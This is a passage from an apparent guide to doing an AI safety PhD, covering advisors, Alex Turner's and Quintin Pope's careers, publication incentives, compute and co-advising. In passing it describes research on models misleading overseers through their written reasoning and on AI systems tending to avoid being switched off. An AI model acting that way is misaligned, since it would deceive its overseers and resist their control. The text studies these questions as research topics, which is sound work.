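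A student with three offers could truthfully describe the same experiments in different ways to different potential advisors. They might tell a safety professor that they want to know whether people can catch a dangerous model by reading its reasoning. They might tell a statistician that doctors are starting to see explanations written by AI systems, and that nobody knows how often those explanations give the real reason for the answer.

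Advice against mentioning the dangers of very capable AI in PhD applications may be a little out of date. One forum commenter mentioned *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom's book on the subject, and still got into good programmes. Professors have heard a lot more about these dangers since then, so mentioning them probably does less harm to an application now, though there seems to be no data on this. Using the professor's own vocabulary still helps. In *Recruitment*, a professor at the University of California, Riverside, who was seeking students to start in autumn 2026, listed "trustworthy AI" and formal methods (using mathematics to prove that a system behaves as specified), and a safety student could work on either.

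Freedman advised applicants to present their interests as an extension of the professor's recent work, and to check the professor's website before writing, because some professors don't want to hear from applicants until the university has accepted them. A Stanford professor of trustworthy AI explains in *Interested in working with me?* that a committee decides on admissions and that he can no longer answer individual inquiries, but that applicants may name him in the application. The PEARLS Lab at the University of California, San Diego, asks applicants to name its professor in the application and also send a short email.

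Students need to word their research interests carefully only in the application. Once they have an offer, they should tell the professor what they want to work on and why, and ask whether the professor would supervise a thesis on it. If the answer is vague, it is worth asking the professor's students whether anyone has tried to write one.

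## Working under an advisor outside AI safety

Only about a hundred professors appear on the public safety lists, so many students who care about safety end up with an advisor who works on something else. Some chose that advisor for good reasons, and others became interested in safety after enrolling. These advisors can let students spend time on safety, but usually can't tell them whether the work matters.

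### Finding the time

An enrolled student can first work on the advisor's projects to earn some freedom, look for a question that interests both of them, do safety research on the side, take advantage of a hands-off advisor, or change advisors. Many students will try more than one of these during a PhD.

Gleave recommends something close to the first option for everyone. He thinks new students should spend a year or two learning to run and write up experiments with someone who has time for them, such as a postdoc, a senior student or a junior professor. At that stage it's fine to work on other people's ideas, even ones unrelated to safety. After that, students should work mostly on their own ideas. The danger is that they never get to, because by the third year a student may be the only person who understands the lab's code, which gives the advisor a good reason to keep them on the project.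 It helps to agree early on when the student can switch, such as after the first accepted paper. Spending two years on other people's ideas leaves three years in a five-year American PhD, but only 18 months in a British one of three and a half years. Gleave suggests that people who have already worked in research for a while may be able to skip the initial training.

A shared question avoids the wait. A student who took the statistician's offer, for example, could use systems that explain their diagnoses to test whether a model's written reasons are its real ones. The statistician would get a paper for the grant, and the student would get a method that might work on other models. Often, though, the safety part shrinks to a sentence in the introduction. *How to do a PhD in AI safety* warns beginners against justifying a project on the grounds that it "might help with safety", and suggests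 asking whether it will improve their own understanding of safety. This is roughly what disappointed Pablo Moreno about quantum computing. A student can check for this by asking which project they would choose if the advisor had no preference. If they would choose a completely different one, they are doing the advisor's project, and should judge it by how much they learn from it.

Side projects need the least cooperation from the advisor. *How to do a PhD in AI safety* recommends having one main project and one side project at any time. One day a week for five years is about 250 days, roughly a year of full-time work, which could be enough for a paper or two. Stephen Casper, the MIT student on the 2021 panel, recommended choosing a topic that is neither too broad nor too narrow, reading and taking notes on 40 or 50 papers about it, and then writing something such as a survey. This needs no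 compute, and he said he would trade any class he had taken for one of these deep dives. But side projects usually lack the main project's conference deadlines and weekly meetings, so students tend to drop them for a month before each deadline and eventually stop returning to them. A co-author who expects a draft makes this less likely. The co-author can be someone the student has never met, as was the case for two of Casper's papers.

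Some students have advisors who barely mind what they do. Andrew Critch, a mathematician who moved into AI safety, advises students in *Deliberate Grad School* to look for flexible programmes. He thinks mathematics, statistics, philosophy and theoretical computer science leave students a lot of free time after their qualifying exams, whereas biology and chemistry can require laboratory work that cleverness can't speed up. Gleave says a student with a hands-off advisor can work on almost any topic, and that three to five years is long enough to try two or more ambitious research agendas. He also says that many people waste this freedom on safe, incremental work, and that some struggle without structure. A student with such an advisor may be stuck for a year before anyone notices.

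Changing advisors is the most drastic option. The new advisor may have no funding for the student, and the student may have to abandon a half-finished project and learn a new field. A student who has already spent two years on the old topic may run out of time. It's much safer to find the new advisor before leaving the old one.

### Alex Turner's PhD

Alex Turner changed advisors to work on AI safety, and then had a lot of freedom. He started his PhD at Oregon State University in autumn 2016, working on computational chemistry. In *Looking back on my alignment PhD* (2022), he says staying in that field would have been awful for him.

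By 2018 he was teaching himself the background to alignment from a reading guide by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that did mathematical work on AI risk. He posted notes on textbooks about set theory, linear algebra, statistics, analysis and AI in *Becoming Stronger*, under the name TurnTrout. He then had the chance to intern for the summer at Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), and decided he would rather be expelled than miss it. This gave him the courage to look for a new advisor who would let him work on safety, "funding be damned".

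The internship also introduced him to other people starting out in the field. CHAI (2018) listed him as one of its five participants at a weekend workshop in August, along with seven from MIRI. One of the MIRI participants, Evan Hubinger, later commented on Turner's best-known paper.

Turner's new advisor was Prasad Tadepalli, a computer science professor at Oregon State. In his dissertation, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Turner names another professor, Alan Fern, as his first advisor, but he doesn't say who supervised the chemistry work. Fern commented on Turner's best-known paper, so the change of advisor doesn't seem to have ended badly.

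In his dissertation, Turner thanks Tadepalli for the freedom to pursue his own directions. Tadepalli co-wrote the best-known paper, so his role was more than administrative, but Turner seems to have picked the problems himself. He told AXRP (2021), a podcast about AI safety research, that he had a stronger instinct than his Oregon State colleagues for noticing when a concept was confused or an important argument lacked detail.

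He first worked on how to stop an AI system from causing side effects that nobody thought to forbid. His method, attainable utility preservation (AUP), gives the system a set of randomly generated goals besides its real one. Before each action, the system compares how well it could achieve each of those goals after acting and after doing nothing. The bigger the average change, the bigger the penalty. For example, pushing a crate into a corner where it gets permanently stuck rules out every goal that needs the crate somewhere else, so the system looks for another route. AUP worked in tiny grid worlds and then in much larger environments based on Conway's Game of Life, a simulation in which patterns of cells grow and die by simple rules.

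His second problem was whether very different goals would lead AI systems to seek power. *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019) defines power, roughly, as how well an agent could do on average across many possible goals. Suppose an agent can either let someone switch it off, which leads to one outcome, or stay on and choose between three others. If each of the four outcomes is equally likely to be its favorite, there is a three in four chance that staying on is its best choice. Turner and his co-authors proved general versions of this result.

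He did the two projects in parallel. He told AXRP that AUP was the more conventional part of his thesis work. For about a year he returned to the power-seeking theory every three months or so without making progress, until on about the third attempt he found how to generalise it. An advisor who had to report on a grant might have told him to stop after the second attempt.

Much of the support for this work came from outside Oregon State. According to the acknowledgements of *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power*, Turner had support from CHAI and from two funders of safety research, the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative and the Long-Term Future Fund, while Tadepalli had funding from the National Science Foundation. The authors thank 29 people by name for feedback, including Hubinger, Gleave and several other safety researchers.

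NeurIPS picked two of Turner's papers as spotlights. He submitted his dissertation in 2022, left for a postdoc at CHAI, and later became a research scientist at Google DeepMind.

Other students would find this hard to copy. Turner changed direction about two years into a PhD that took six. In Britain, he would have had one or two years left at that point. He also found safety funders willing to support him, and a professor at his own university who was happy to supervise a thesis on a problem that someone else considered important.

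### What he thinks he got wrong

Turner is proud of his PhD, but *Looking back on my alignment PhD* is mostly about his mistakes. He covers only the last four years because including the first two would have made the list far too long.

Several of the mistakes were about other people's opinions. He studied topology and geometry partly because he wanted to know as much as researchers he admired, including Buck Shlegeris and Paul Christiano, and felt he owed a debt until he did. He worried that someone would tear his posts apart, so he put effort into making them hard to criticise. When a respected person wrote something confusing, he assumed that he had misunderstood it.

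Turner also kept to familiar problems. In 2019 Daniel Filan, who later interviewed him for the podcast, suggested that he write down an end-to-end picture of the alignment problem. Turner felt he wasn't ready and told himself it made more sense to read more papers first. He went on proving theorems because they had clear boundaries and felt good to finish. He now thinks he should have stopped working on AUP and power-seeking much earlier. He calls AUP "pointless for AGI alignment" (AGI is AI that can do most things people can).

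He blames himself for two other things. He avoided admitting how little hope he had for the existing approaches to alignment. When he hurt his hands in 2018 and couldn't type, he felt this had ruined his story as a promising young researcher, and he became dejected.

Some people who replied thought he was being too hard on himself. One commenter with a PhD said most of this was a normal part of going from student to independent researcher. A beginner who finds a paper confusing has usually misunderstood it, so it makes sense to defer to others at first and less with experience. The commenter worried that readers would refuse from the start to catch up with or defer to anyone.

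### Would a safety expert have caught these mistakes?

An advisor who worked on safety could have helped Turner most with the choice of problems. They might have asked every few months what AUP was for, told him which mathematics he would use, and set a deadline for him to write the end-to-end picture. Filan gave Turner the right advice three years before Turner finished but had no authority over him, whereas an advisor who met with him weekly could have asked to see the draft.

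I wouldn't be confident that an expert would have told him to stop, though.

 

Many safety researchers took both topics seriously at the time, and a good number commented on the power-seeking paper. One person who had also worked on impact measures, the family of methods that includes AUP, agreed in a comment on Turner's essay that these methods weren't very useful for alignment. But this person thought the power-seeking work was worth doing, and had often sent it to researchers at DeepMind as the best explanation of the problem for people who wanted a formal paper.

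By 2024 Turner had come to think the power-seeking papers were wrong to treat reward as the trained system's goal, and he wrote that he sometimes fantasises about retracting the best-known one. He described this as a confusion common around 2018 on LessWrong, the forum where much of the early discussion of alignment took place. An advisor from that community would probably have made the same mistake.

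A safety advisor would have been less help with Turner's other mistakes. Nobody else could easily see that he was protecting his reputation or hiding his pessimism from himself. His habit of deferring to well-known safety researchers might have got worse if one of them had been his advisor.

### Quintin Pope's safety work on the side

Turner says he noticed many of these mistakes in spring 2022, partly because of Quintin Pope, another Oregon State PhD student, who had come to him with a new theory of how people's values form and what this implies for training AI. Turner thought the theory had about a 5% chance of leading fairly directly to a solution to alignment, and decided this was enough to risk looking silly by promoting it.

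Pope had handled his own PhD differently. According to Oregon State University's *The conscience of AI* (2024), he enrolled in autumn 2019 because he was interested in alignment, and chose the university for its AI research and its record of consistent funding. He worked with Xiaoli Fern, a computer science professor, on how language models classify text. They studied how tiny changes to a film review could change a model's classification from positive to negative, and a leading language processing conference accepted their paper in 2021.

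This was close to a shared question, since almost anyone who uses a model has a problem if a few words can change its answer. Alongside this research, Pope wrote about alignment. In September 2023 he won a $50,000 first prize in an essay contest run by the funder Open Philanthropy for arguing that human evolution gives no evidence that AI will suddenly escape our control. He also became much less worried about AI, and put the chance of "pure AI doom" at under 1%. The university attributes some of this change to his research.

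Pope's story comes from his university's publicity, and Turner's from someone whose career went well. Students whose side projects failed rarely write essays about them, so these two cases probably make working under an advisor outside AI safety look easier than it is. Pope and Turner could also discuss safety with each other, while a student who is the only person in the department interested in it would have to find people to talk to elsewhere.

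### Learning to judge what matters

AUP is a good example of Gleave's claim that a PhD teaches students to predict results but not to judge whether the results matter for safety. Turner correctly expected his method to carry over from small environments to large ones, and reviewers liked the paper. He would not have learned that there was a problem from the ordinary experience of a PhD student.

Turner's objection to AUP needed no experiment. The method changes the reward that developers give a system during training. That is enough for a simple agent that works out the best action for whatever reward it has. But nobody knows how to predict what goals a large neural network will learn from a given reward, so a more careful reward may not produce a more careful system. A student could have found this problem by assuming that AUP worked perfectly and asking what the developer of a very capable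 system would do with it. By 2024 he was slightly more hopeful. He thought AUP might one day help make AI agents check with people before doing anything drastic, but added that asking them to might work just as well.

Gleave suggests that students without safety researchers around them go to safety conferences and workshops, work from a shared safety office, or do an internship at a safety nonprofit or on a company's safety team. Internships probably teach the most, because students spend several months watching experienced people decide what to work on. Workshops last a few days, so they're better for meeting people who might later comment on a proposal. The shared offices are mostly in London and the San Francisco Bay Area, so they aren't much use to a student in Oregon or Madrid except for visits.

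Students can start a reading group anywhere with two or three interested people. In one format that Gleave says works well, one person studies an outside safety researcher's agenda and opens the meeting by explaining and justifying it, and then everyone debates it. This feels less personal than criticising someone in the room. He also recommends sessions for presenting half-finished ideas, and others where the group makes sure it understands a proposal, then tries to fix it, and only then criticises the improved version. A group of beginners may all make the same mistake, so it's worth occasionally inviting someone who knows more.

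Students can also practise alone. *How to do a PhD in AI safety* advises them to write a research agenda that explains how the work would reduce the risk from AI, how it fits with what other people are doing, and how each of their projects fits into it. The first draft should take at least a day, and students should keep coming back to it. Filan gave Turner very similar advice. Working on the agenda is easy to put off, so it makes sense to tie it to an existing event, such as the annual review many universities require.

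None of these remedies is reliable. Turner had done an internship, attended a workshop and received comments from many safety researchers, and he still thinks he spent years on the wrong problems. But these remedies do give students several opinions to compare, which is better than relying on their own judgment or that of an advisor who has never thought about the question.

### Learn machine learning first, or start on safety at once?

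Some people think students should become very good at machine learning before attempting safety research. Buck Shlegeris, one of the researchers Turner was trying to catch up with, suggested this in 2019 to someone who wanted advice for a fairly good machine learning student. He was sceptical of most of the research that such students try to make relevant to safety, because it usually seemed to him not to help with any of the core difficulties.

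Someone replied that a few topics in mainstream machine learning are much more valuable than average. They gave the example of interpretability, where a student could develop an intuitive understanding of what goes on inside models without a specific plan for using it. A student with an ordinary machine learning advisor could often work on this without a special arrangement.

Commenters on Gleave's essay made a more general version of the argument. One suggested that a PhD might triple the quality of someone's research, which could make it worthwhile even if it halved the time they had for research. Another pointed out that people confuse expecting transformative AI within ten years with expecting it ten years from now. If it could come at any point, some students would still be in training when it arrived.

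To illustrate the difference with made-up numbers, suppose one student starts safety work now, and another trains for five years and then does work that is three times as good. The table counts each year of the first student's work as one unit.

| When transformative AI arrives | Start now | Train for five years first |
|---|---|---|
| In exactly ten years | 10 | 15 |
| At the end of any of the next ten years, all equally likely | 5.5 | 4.5 |
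| At the end of any of the next twenty years, all equally likely | 10.5 | 18 |

Training first scores much higher than starting now if timelines are long, and slightly lower if AI could arrive in any of the next ten years. The comparison underrates both students, because the one who starts now would improve with practice, and the one who trains first might do something useful before graduating. If the student who trains first spent half of the PhD on safety work and still became three times as good, their score in the middle row would rise from 4.5 to 6.5, higher than the score for starting now. The threefold improvement is only a guess, though, and would be optimistic for a student with a poor advisor.

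*Why You Shouldn't Do a PhD*, by the former student in Germany, is more critical of doing a PhD. It says anyone doing one mainly to gain skills or credibility should consider working on safety directly instead, especially if timelines might be short. The author also thinks a great mentor matters more than anything else, so this advice is weaker for someone who already has one.

Turner's PhD is evidence for both sides. He worked on safety from 2018, and much of what he produced was the kind of research that Shlegeris doubted. But by working on problems he chose himself, he also learned to write papers, prove difficult theorems and judge what was worth examining more closely, and this work led to jobs in safety. A lot of his preparation was a poor use of time. In a comment on Turner's essay, someone who appears to be Shlegeris admitted to a similar mistake. He had learned a lot of science because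 he found it exciting, when applied mathematics and computer science would probably have helped his research more per hour.

Following Shlegeris's advice also differs less from doing safety research than it did in 2019, because so much safety research now consists of experiments on language models. A student who tests whether a model's written reasoning is accurate has to learn to run models, build datasets and compare results with a baseline, all of which they would also learn on an ordinary machine learning project.

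A student whose advisor is good at machine learning is probably best off spending the first year or two mostly on the advisor's projects, with about a day a week for a small safety project. The advisor can teach technical skills better than most safety researchers could, and the small project gives the student early practice in asking whether a result would matter. *How to do a PhD in AI safety* describes working on other people's priorities as a kind of trade, because researchers are more likely to listen later to someone who has contributed to what they care about. It also warns that students can gradually adopt those priorities, and will eventually have to work on what they themselves think is important.

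This plan doesn't work if the advisor's field is far from machine learning. Two more years of computational chemistry would have taught Turner little that he needed for alignment, and he was probably right to leave even before he knew who would pay him.

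## How academic incentives decide which projects advisors support

Advisors mostly support projects that are likely to become papers at major conferences and that fit a grant they already have. Some safety topics meet both conditions, and conferences now publish far more safety papers than five years ago, but most of them cover a few topics. No study seems to have directly measured how incentives change what advisors approve. The evidence consists of researchers' accounts of their own experience and counts of published papers.

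### From tenure to the student's project

In the US, a new professor usually has about six years to earn tenure, a permanent post. The university looks at publications, teaching and, in many departments, how much grant money the professor has brought in. Allen and Taufer, both computing professors, write mostly from their own experience in *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (2026). They say universities often treat winning grants as a sign of excellent research. They think that when promotion depends on grants, professors may reasonably study what is fundable instead of what they consider most important.

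Grants have become harder to win. In the 2025 fiscal year, the National Science Foundation (NSF) made about 20% fewer new grants, and the share of proposals that succeeded fell from 26% to 19%. A professor who badly needs the next proposal to succeed will probably avoid topics that might confuse reviewers.

Funding seems to influence which topics researchers choose. In a survey of software engineering researchers, *Taking a Pulse on How Generative AI is Reshaping the Software Engineering Research Landscape* (2026), 58% felt pressure to link their work to generative AI or collaborate with AI researchers, in order to stay relevant, make progress or secure funding. One respondent said that anyone who leaves generative AI out of a project proposal is "irrelevant".

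The same pressure could lead professors towards safety research if funders paid for it. The Future of Life Institute offers the professors on its list money for students. Governments have also funded some kinds of safety research for years. A commenter on *We Should Prepare for a Larger Representation of Academia in AI Safety* gave the example of Assured Autonomy, a programme run by DARPA, the US military's research agency, on how to show that machines that learn will behave safely. A student on a grant like that could accurately call their thesis safety research but have little room to study deception in language models.

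Public money matters most to the typical professor. In *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research*, Hao, Huang and colleagues (2025) looked at papers on foundation models, which are large models that people adapt to many tasks. Of the roughly 1,000 papers that named a type of funder, about 85% had money from governments and only 10% from foundations, which pay for much of the work on catastrophic risks. Nobody seems to have measured whether calls for safety proposals change the topics that professors give their students.

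Professors also need papers to get promoted and to win their next grant. In machine learning, the papers that count most appear at a few yearly conferences, which reject most submissions. NeurIPS, one of these conferences, accepted 5,290 of 21,575 main-track papers in 2025, or 24.5%, according to its *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025).

A paper's chance of acceptance depends on its topic. Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Reviewer Scores Are Not Comparable Across Research Areas in ML Peer Review*, studied 50,289 papers submitted to ICLR, another leading conference, between 2021 and 2026. Acceptance rates ranged from 18% for papers on recognition to 46% for papers on radiance fields, a way of building 3D scenes from photographs. Better researchers may have chosen the more successful topics, but topic still helped to predict acceptance among papers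 with the same reviewer score. In 2026, among papers scoring about 5 out of 10, the typical difference in acceptance rate between two topics was six percentage points.

Papers on a new topic are accepted more often before the topic gets crowded. Submissions on test-time scaling, which means letting a model compute for longer before it answers, rose from 34 in 2025 to 323 in 2026, and the acceptance rate fell from 56% to 37.5%. An advisor who follows the field closely therefore has good reason to steer a student towards a new and popular topic, whatever its value for safety.

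Academic incentives influence how advisors respond to a student's idea. *Why You Shouldn't Do a PhD*, by a former student in Germany, says that many academics first ask whether an idea would make a publishable and popular paper. The commenter who mentioned DARPA thought it was hard to publish in a serious AI venue without demonstrating that something works or using theory to explain something already observed, and couldn't imagine how a student would get enough papers for a dissertation out of aligning a fully autonomous agent with the interests of all humans.

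*The Hardness of Achieving Impact in AI for Social Impact Research* (2025) draws on interviews with researchers who apply AI to social problems. One described a PhD student who spends months on engineering to get a system into use, with no clear route to a paper, while classmates publish three papers a year. Another had disguised field work as an "applications" section to improve a paper's chances. These are only a few interviews in a neighbouring field, but a safety student who wants to test a safeguard in a real organisation would probably face much the same problem.

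Students adapt to these incentives, often before the advisor has to refuse anything. After a year in a group, they know which proposals their advisor will discuss at length, and they stop bringing the ones that get only a polite nod. They also need papers to get a job, which gives them their own reason to choose publishable projects. It would therefore be hard to measure how the incentives affect advisors by counting the proposals they reject.

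### Three projects and two rankings

Suppose a student wants to know whether people could catch a dangerous model by reading its reasoning, and brings an advisor three ideas:

- **A benchmark.** The student writes a few thousand questions, some with a hint planted in them, and measures how often models that use the hint admit it in their written reasoning.
- **An interpretability study.** The student looks inside an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, for signs that it has settled on an answer before it starts to write out its reasoning.
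- **A conceptual threat analysis.** The student does no experiments, and instead works out how a model that knew people were reading its reasoning could mislead them, and which safeguards would still work.

All the numbers in this example are invented. The safety value is the student's own estimate on a scale of one to ten.

| | Benchmark | Interpretability study | Threat analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
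| Chance that a major conference accepts it | 40% | 60% | 15% |
| Months of full-time work | 6 | 8 | 6 |
| Safety value | 3 | 6 | 8 |

The advisor pays the student from a grant for testing language models. The student spends half of his time on routine tests and reports for the funder, which won't lead to a paper. The funder would accept the benchmark in place of these, so the student could work on it full-time. The other two projects would take twice as long because he could work on them only half-time.

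The next table shows expected papers per year, which the advisor cares about, and safety value per year, which the student cares about. The benchmark, for example, has a 40% chance of producing a paper every six months, which gives 0.8 expected papers a year.

| | Benchmark | Interpretability study | Threat analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers per year, paid from the grant | 0.8 | 0.45 | 0.15 |
| Safety value per year, paid from the grant | 6 | 4.5 | 8 |
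| Papers per year, on an external fellowship | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Safety value per year, on an external fellowship | 6 | 9 | 16 |

While the grant funds the student, the advisor's first choice is the benchmark and the student's is the threat analysis. They will probably settle on the benchmark, because it is the student's second choice and the threat analysis is the advisor's last. If the student wins an external fellowship, the routine work disappears, and the interpretability study becomes the advisor's first choice and the student's second. They will then probably choose the interpretability study, which is worth 50% more per year to the student than the benchmark.

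Even with a fellowship paying the student, the advisor still ranks the threat analysis last because conferences are unlikely to accept it, and the funding doesn't change that. The student might still get permission to work on it one day a week.

Small changes would alter the result. If the benchmark had a 50% chance of acceptance, the advisor would prefer it even with the fellowship. Losing half a paper a year also matters much less to a professor with tenure than to one who comes up for tenure next spring. A professor who cares about safety might add some of the student's safety value to their own score.

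### Which safety topics get published

Students whose advisors worry that safety work won't get published can point to its growth at leading AI conferences. *Whose Safety?* (Silva and Oduro, 2026) used a language model to classify the titles and abstracts of 69,290 papers accepted at ten of these conferences between 2020 and 2025. Under its definition of safety, which centred on very capable systems, the number of safety papers rose from 34 in 2020 (0.5% of that year's papers) to 1,282 in 2025 (6.4%).

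However, the papers were unevenly spread across topics:

| Main topic | Papers, 2020–2025 | Share of all 2,182 safety papers |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 761 | 34.9% |
| Red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) | 422 | 19.3% |
| Alignment training | 398 | 18.2% |
| Scalable oversight | 113 | 5.2% |
| Agent foundations (mathematical theory of goal-directed systems) | 37 | 1.7% |
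| Policy and governance | 21 | 1.0% |
| Scheming and deception | 14 | 0.6% |
| Dangerous-capability evaluations | 11 | 0.5% |
| Control (limiting the harm that an untrustworthy model can do) | 2 | 0.1% |

About 94% of the safety papers relied on automated metrics, and only about 1% included studies with people. This is consistent with researchers choosing projects that give a clear number within a few months. Interpretability was more popular than most alignment topics, as forum commenters predicted in 2023, but alignment training was popular too.

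The counts are weak evidence about advisors in particular. They include papers from companies and leave out rejected papers and ideas that never became papers. Each paper has only one main topic, so a study that used interpretability to detect deception may be counted in the first row. Control became a common name for a research area only towards the end of the period. Some researchers on scheming and dangerous capabilities work at companies and nonprofits, which can publish a report on their own website without submitting it to a conference.

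*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, mentioned earlier, compares six American universities with five companies, whose researchers don't need tenure. Safety and reliability made up 12% of the universities' papers on generative AI and 16% of the companies'. Company researchers concentrated on alignment and on testing models before release. Academics did most of the work on bias and wrote 53 papers on misinformation, compared with the companies' eight.

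Companies also neglect topics that don't suit them. A company has little reason to publish evidence that its product misleads people, whereas an assistant professor could advance their career by doing so. The comparison can't show how much of the difference comes from academic incentives, because company researchers also have more compute and can study their own models. It also ends in March 2025, before most of the safety papers in the newer count came out.

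Conceptual work such as the threat analysis could be submitted as a position paper, which argues for a view. NeurIPS and ICML, another major conference, have both created tracks for these papers. *An Investigation of the NeurIPS and ICML 2025 Position Tracks* (Yang, Li and Liu, 2026) classified 143 of the 191 publicly available submissions from 2025 as proposals to improve an existing practice, such as benchmarking, and only 33 as proposals for a new direction.

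They suggest that hiring and tenure committees may see a paper proposing a new direction as speculation, and that junior researchers therefore avoid writing one. They didn't measure this. But reviewers gave the two kinds of paper almost identical average scores, 6.29 and 6.24 out of 10, so the shortage probably starts before review, when people decide what to write. However, authors can withdraw rejected papers from public view, which may hide some harsh reviews. The NeurIPS track accepted only 40 papers in 2025, compared with 5,290 in the main track, so few advisors will plan a student's thesis around it.

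### The case for and against publication pressure

Gleave concedes that academic incentives are mostly unrelated to real-world impact, but he thinks that pressure to publish also helps students. They learn to write for a general audience of machine learning researchers and to defend their work against people who don't already agree with them. Papers get noticed outside the small circle of colleagues and forum readers who follow safety, so they can influence other researchers' work and help build a consensus that safety matters. Leon Lang similarly wrote in his 2023 post that academics mostly read papers, so someone has to turn the best ideas from safety forums into papers before academics will take them up.

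This could change the student's own ranking in the example. Suppose a result that no conference accepts is worth a quarter as much for safety, because fewer people read it. With the fellowship, the threat analysis falls from 16 points a year to 5.8, because it has an 85% chance of rejection. The interpretability study falls only from 9 to 6.3 and becomes the student's first choice as well as the advisor's. If rejected work kept more than 30% of its value, the threat analysis would still rank first. It is quite plausible that rejected safety work keeps that much, since many safety researchers read forum posts and a good analysis can reach the few people who would use it without a conference.

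Publication should also make the work more careful, because reviewers can ask for missing baselines and students who expect this will run them before submitting. But in the position tracks, Yang and colleagues found almost no relationship between a paper's score and how closely its argument was tied to evidence such as a measurement or an experiment. Their measure of evidence was rough, since two language models agreed on it for only half of the papers. Reviewers of ordinary experimental papers may also be stricter.

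Reviewers are also much better at checking whether a result is right than whether it matters. For example, the NeurIPS reviewers who liked Alex Turner's papers had no particular reason to look for the problems he later found in them.

An advisor has a stake in the student's success, which is an advantage over having a manager who could replace the student. But that stake only covers success that universities can see. The advisor may sincerely believe that dropping the threat analysis is in the student's interest, and for an academic career they would probably be right.

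In the survey by Hao and colleagues, the median foundation model project took about four months. The strongest argument against pressure to publish is that students who have to produce papers at that pace won't start something that could take two years and fail. Few advisors with a tenure deadline would have been comfortable with Turner spending a year returning to the same theory without progress. Publishing quickly probably helps most in the first year or two, when the student is learning to run and report experiments, and does more harm later, when the student could attempt something difficult.

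Students can sometimes make a conceptual project publishable by adding something that other researchers can use. Yang and colleagues point to *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which described five kinds of problem in prose and proposed experiments for each. The student with the threat analysis could pick one way a model might mislead its readers and test it on a small model. This would take a few more months, but it would give the advisor a result to show and help the student check whether the argument holds in practice.

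### Compute and closed models

Even an enthusiastic advisor can't match a large AI company's computing equipment. In a 2024 survey cited by Allen and Taufer, a typical academic AI researcher could use about four GPUs (the processors that train and run models) at a time, and 85% had no budget for cloud computing.

Hao and colleagues found that accepted foundation model papers reported using a median of four GPUs. The real number is probably somewhat higher, because nearly half of the first authors they could check had used more GPUs than their paper indicated. Only pre-training, the first and most expensive stage of building a model, needed clearly more. At two bytes per parameter, a model with 7 billion parameters takes about 14 gigabytes of memory and fits easily on one good GPU. A model with 70 billion takes about 140 gigabytes and just fits across four 40-gigabyte GPUs. Training a model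 takes several times as much memory as running it, so a student with four GPUs can run fairly large models but can fully retrain only small ones.

Limited compute makes experiments harder to run and papers harder to publish. Hao and colleagues found that papers whose authors had more GPUs were more likely to be accepted, although richer universities may also have better-known researchers and more helpful colleagues, which could contribute to the difference. In interviews for *The Trust Paradox* (2026), all three researchers who worked on language processing said that reviewers expect comparisons with the best current models. One participant said that reviewers sometimes asked for larger models, which was impossible on an academic budget. Another participant avoided the problem by looking for topics that the popular leaderboards don't cover. That seems a good strategy for safety students,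 since few companies compete on leaderboards for honest reasoning.

The developer of a closed model lets people send it questions but doesn't release its parameters, so a student can't see what happens inside the model and may not know when the developer changes it. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) argues that closed models are generally unsuitable for research that evaluates models, compares them or studies their internals. This view is strict, because some safety questions are about a particular product and can only be answered by testing it.

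Open-weight models are the usual alternative. Students who lack the hardware to run a large one can use the National Deep Inference Fabric in the US or its European counterpart, eDIF, which give researchers free access to the internal states of widely used open-weight models. This makes the interpretability study feasible almost anywhere, but the student can't be sure that a closed, more capable model would behave the same way.

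Companies and public bodies also give academics access to AI tools and computing time. *After the Award* (Lavinda, 2026) examined ten programmes open in September 2026, including credits from OpenAI and Anthropic and computing time from the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR), an American public programme. Half restricted which types of institution could apply, and six didn't state how long the access lasted. Winning an award may not be enough to get access. Lavinda, a chemist, received 25 places on one company's scientific plan, but her university required her to ask its IT department before using them. Eighteen days later she had only an automatic acknowledgement. That is one case at one university, but a student whose thesis depends on such an award should ask about local approval before planning experiments around it.

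The credit programmes on that list would not help anyone study what happens when millions of people use a system, because only the company has the conversation logs and incident reports. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* found only four papers on moderation and filtering among the 1,178 safety and reliability papers it examined, and the shortage of data is a likely reason.

These limits still leave plenty of thesis topics:

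| Work | What the student needs | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | An open-weight model and a few GPUs, or free remote access | The findings may not apply to the most capable models |
| Red-teaming and benchmarks | Credits for closed models, or open-weight models | A developer may change or withdraw a closed model |
| Training a small model to misbehave and testing safeguards on it | A few GPUs | A larger model might get around the same safeguards |
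| Theory, threat analysis and governance | Mostly time | Few papers at major machine learning conferences |
| Large pre-training experiments | Far more GPUs than most groups have | Cost |
| How deployed systems affect their users | Company logs, or many volunteers | Companies rarely share the logs |

In the example, the threat analysis needs the least equipment but is the hardest to publish. The interpretability study is the safest choice for a student with an ordinary advisor and four GPUs, and unsurprisingly, interpretability papers are also the most common kind of safety paper.

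Students can do only part of the work on some questions. A student working on the Oxford question about proving what computation went into training a model could design a method and try it on a small training run. They couldn't find out whether the method slows down a run that uses tens of thousands of GPUs, which a developer would want to know before agreeing to use it.

An academic answering questions on a forum said that university researchers can often show that an idea works on a model of about 7 billion parameters, but then need somebody with a bigger budget to like the result and repeat it at a larger scale. The academic regularly dropped ideas for experiments for lack of compute. A researcher at an AI company can sometimes run the larger experiment, so a student with a question like the Oxford one should look for such a person before committing a thesis to it.

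## Co-advising with researchers at labs and nonprofits

If a student's advisor can't tell whether the student's work would make AI safer, a researcher at an AI company, a safety nonprofit or a government institute can sometimes help. These researchers may also be able to offer compute or access to models, but there aren't enough of them for every student who wants one.

The outside researcher can be a co-advisor, with a formal role in supervising the thesis, or sit on the thesis committee. The student can take a job or internship at the researcher's organisation. Or the researcher can be an outside mentor, who gives advice but has no role at the university. Contracts vary, but these are the usual terms:

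| | Co-advisor or committee member | Job or internship | Outside mentor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who signs | Student, advisor and university, often with the outside employer | Student and employer, usually with the university's permission | Often nobody |
| Who pays the student | The university, the outside organisation or both | The employer | Whoever paid before, sometimes with a fellowship on top |
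| Who sets the topic | The student and both advisors | Mostly the employer | The student and advisor, with suggestions from the mentor |
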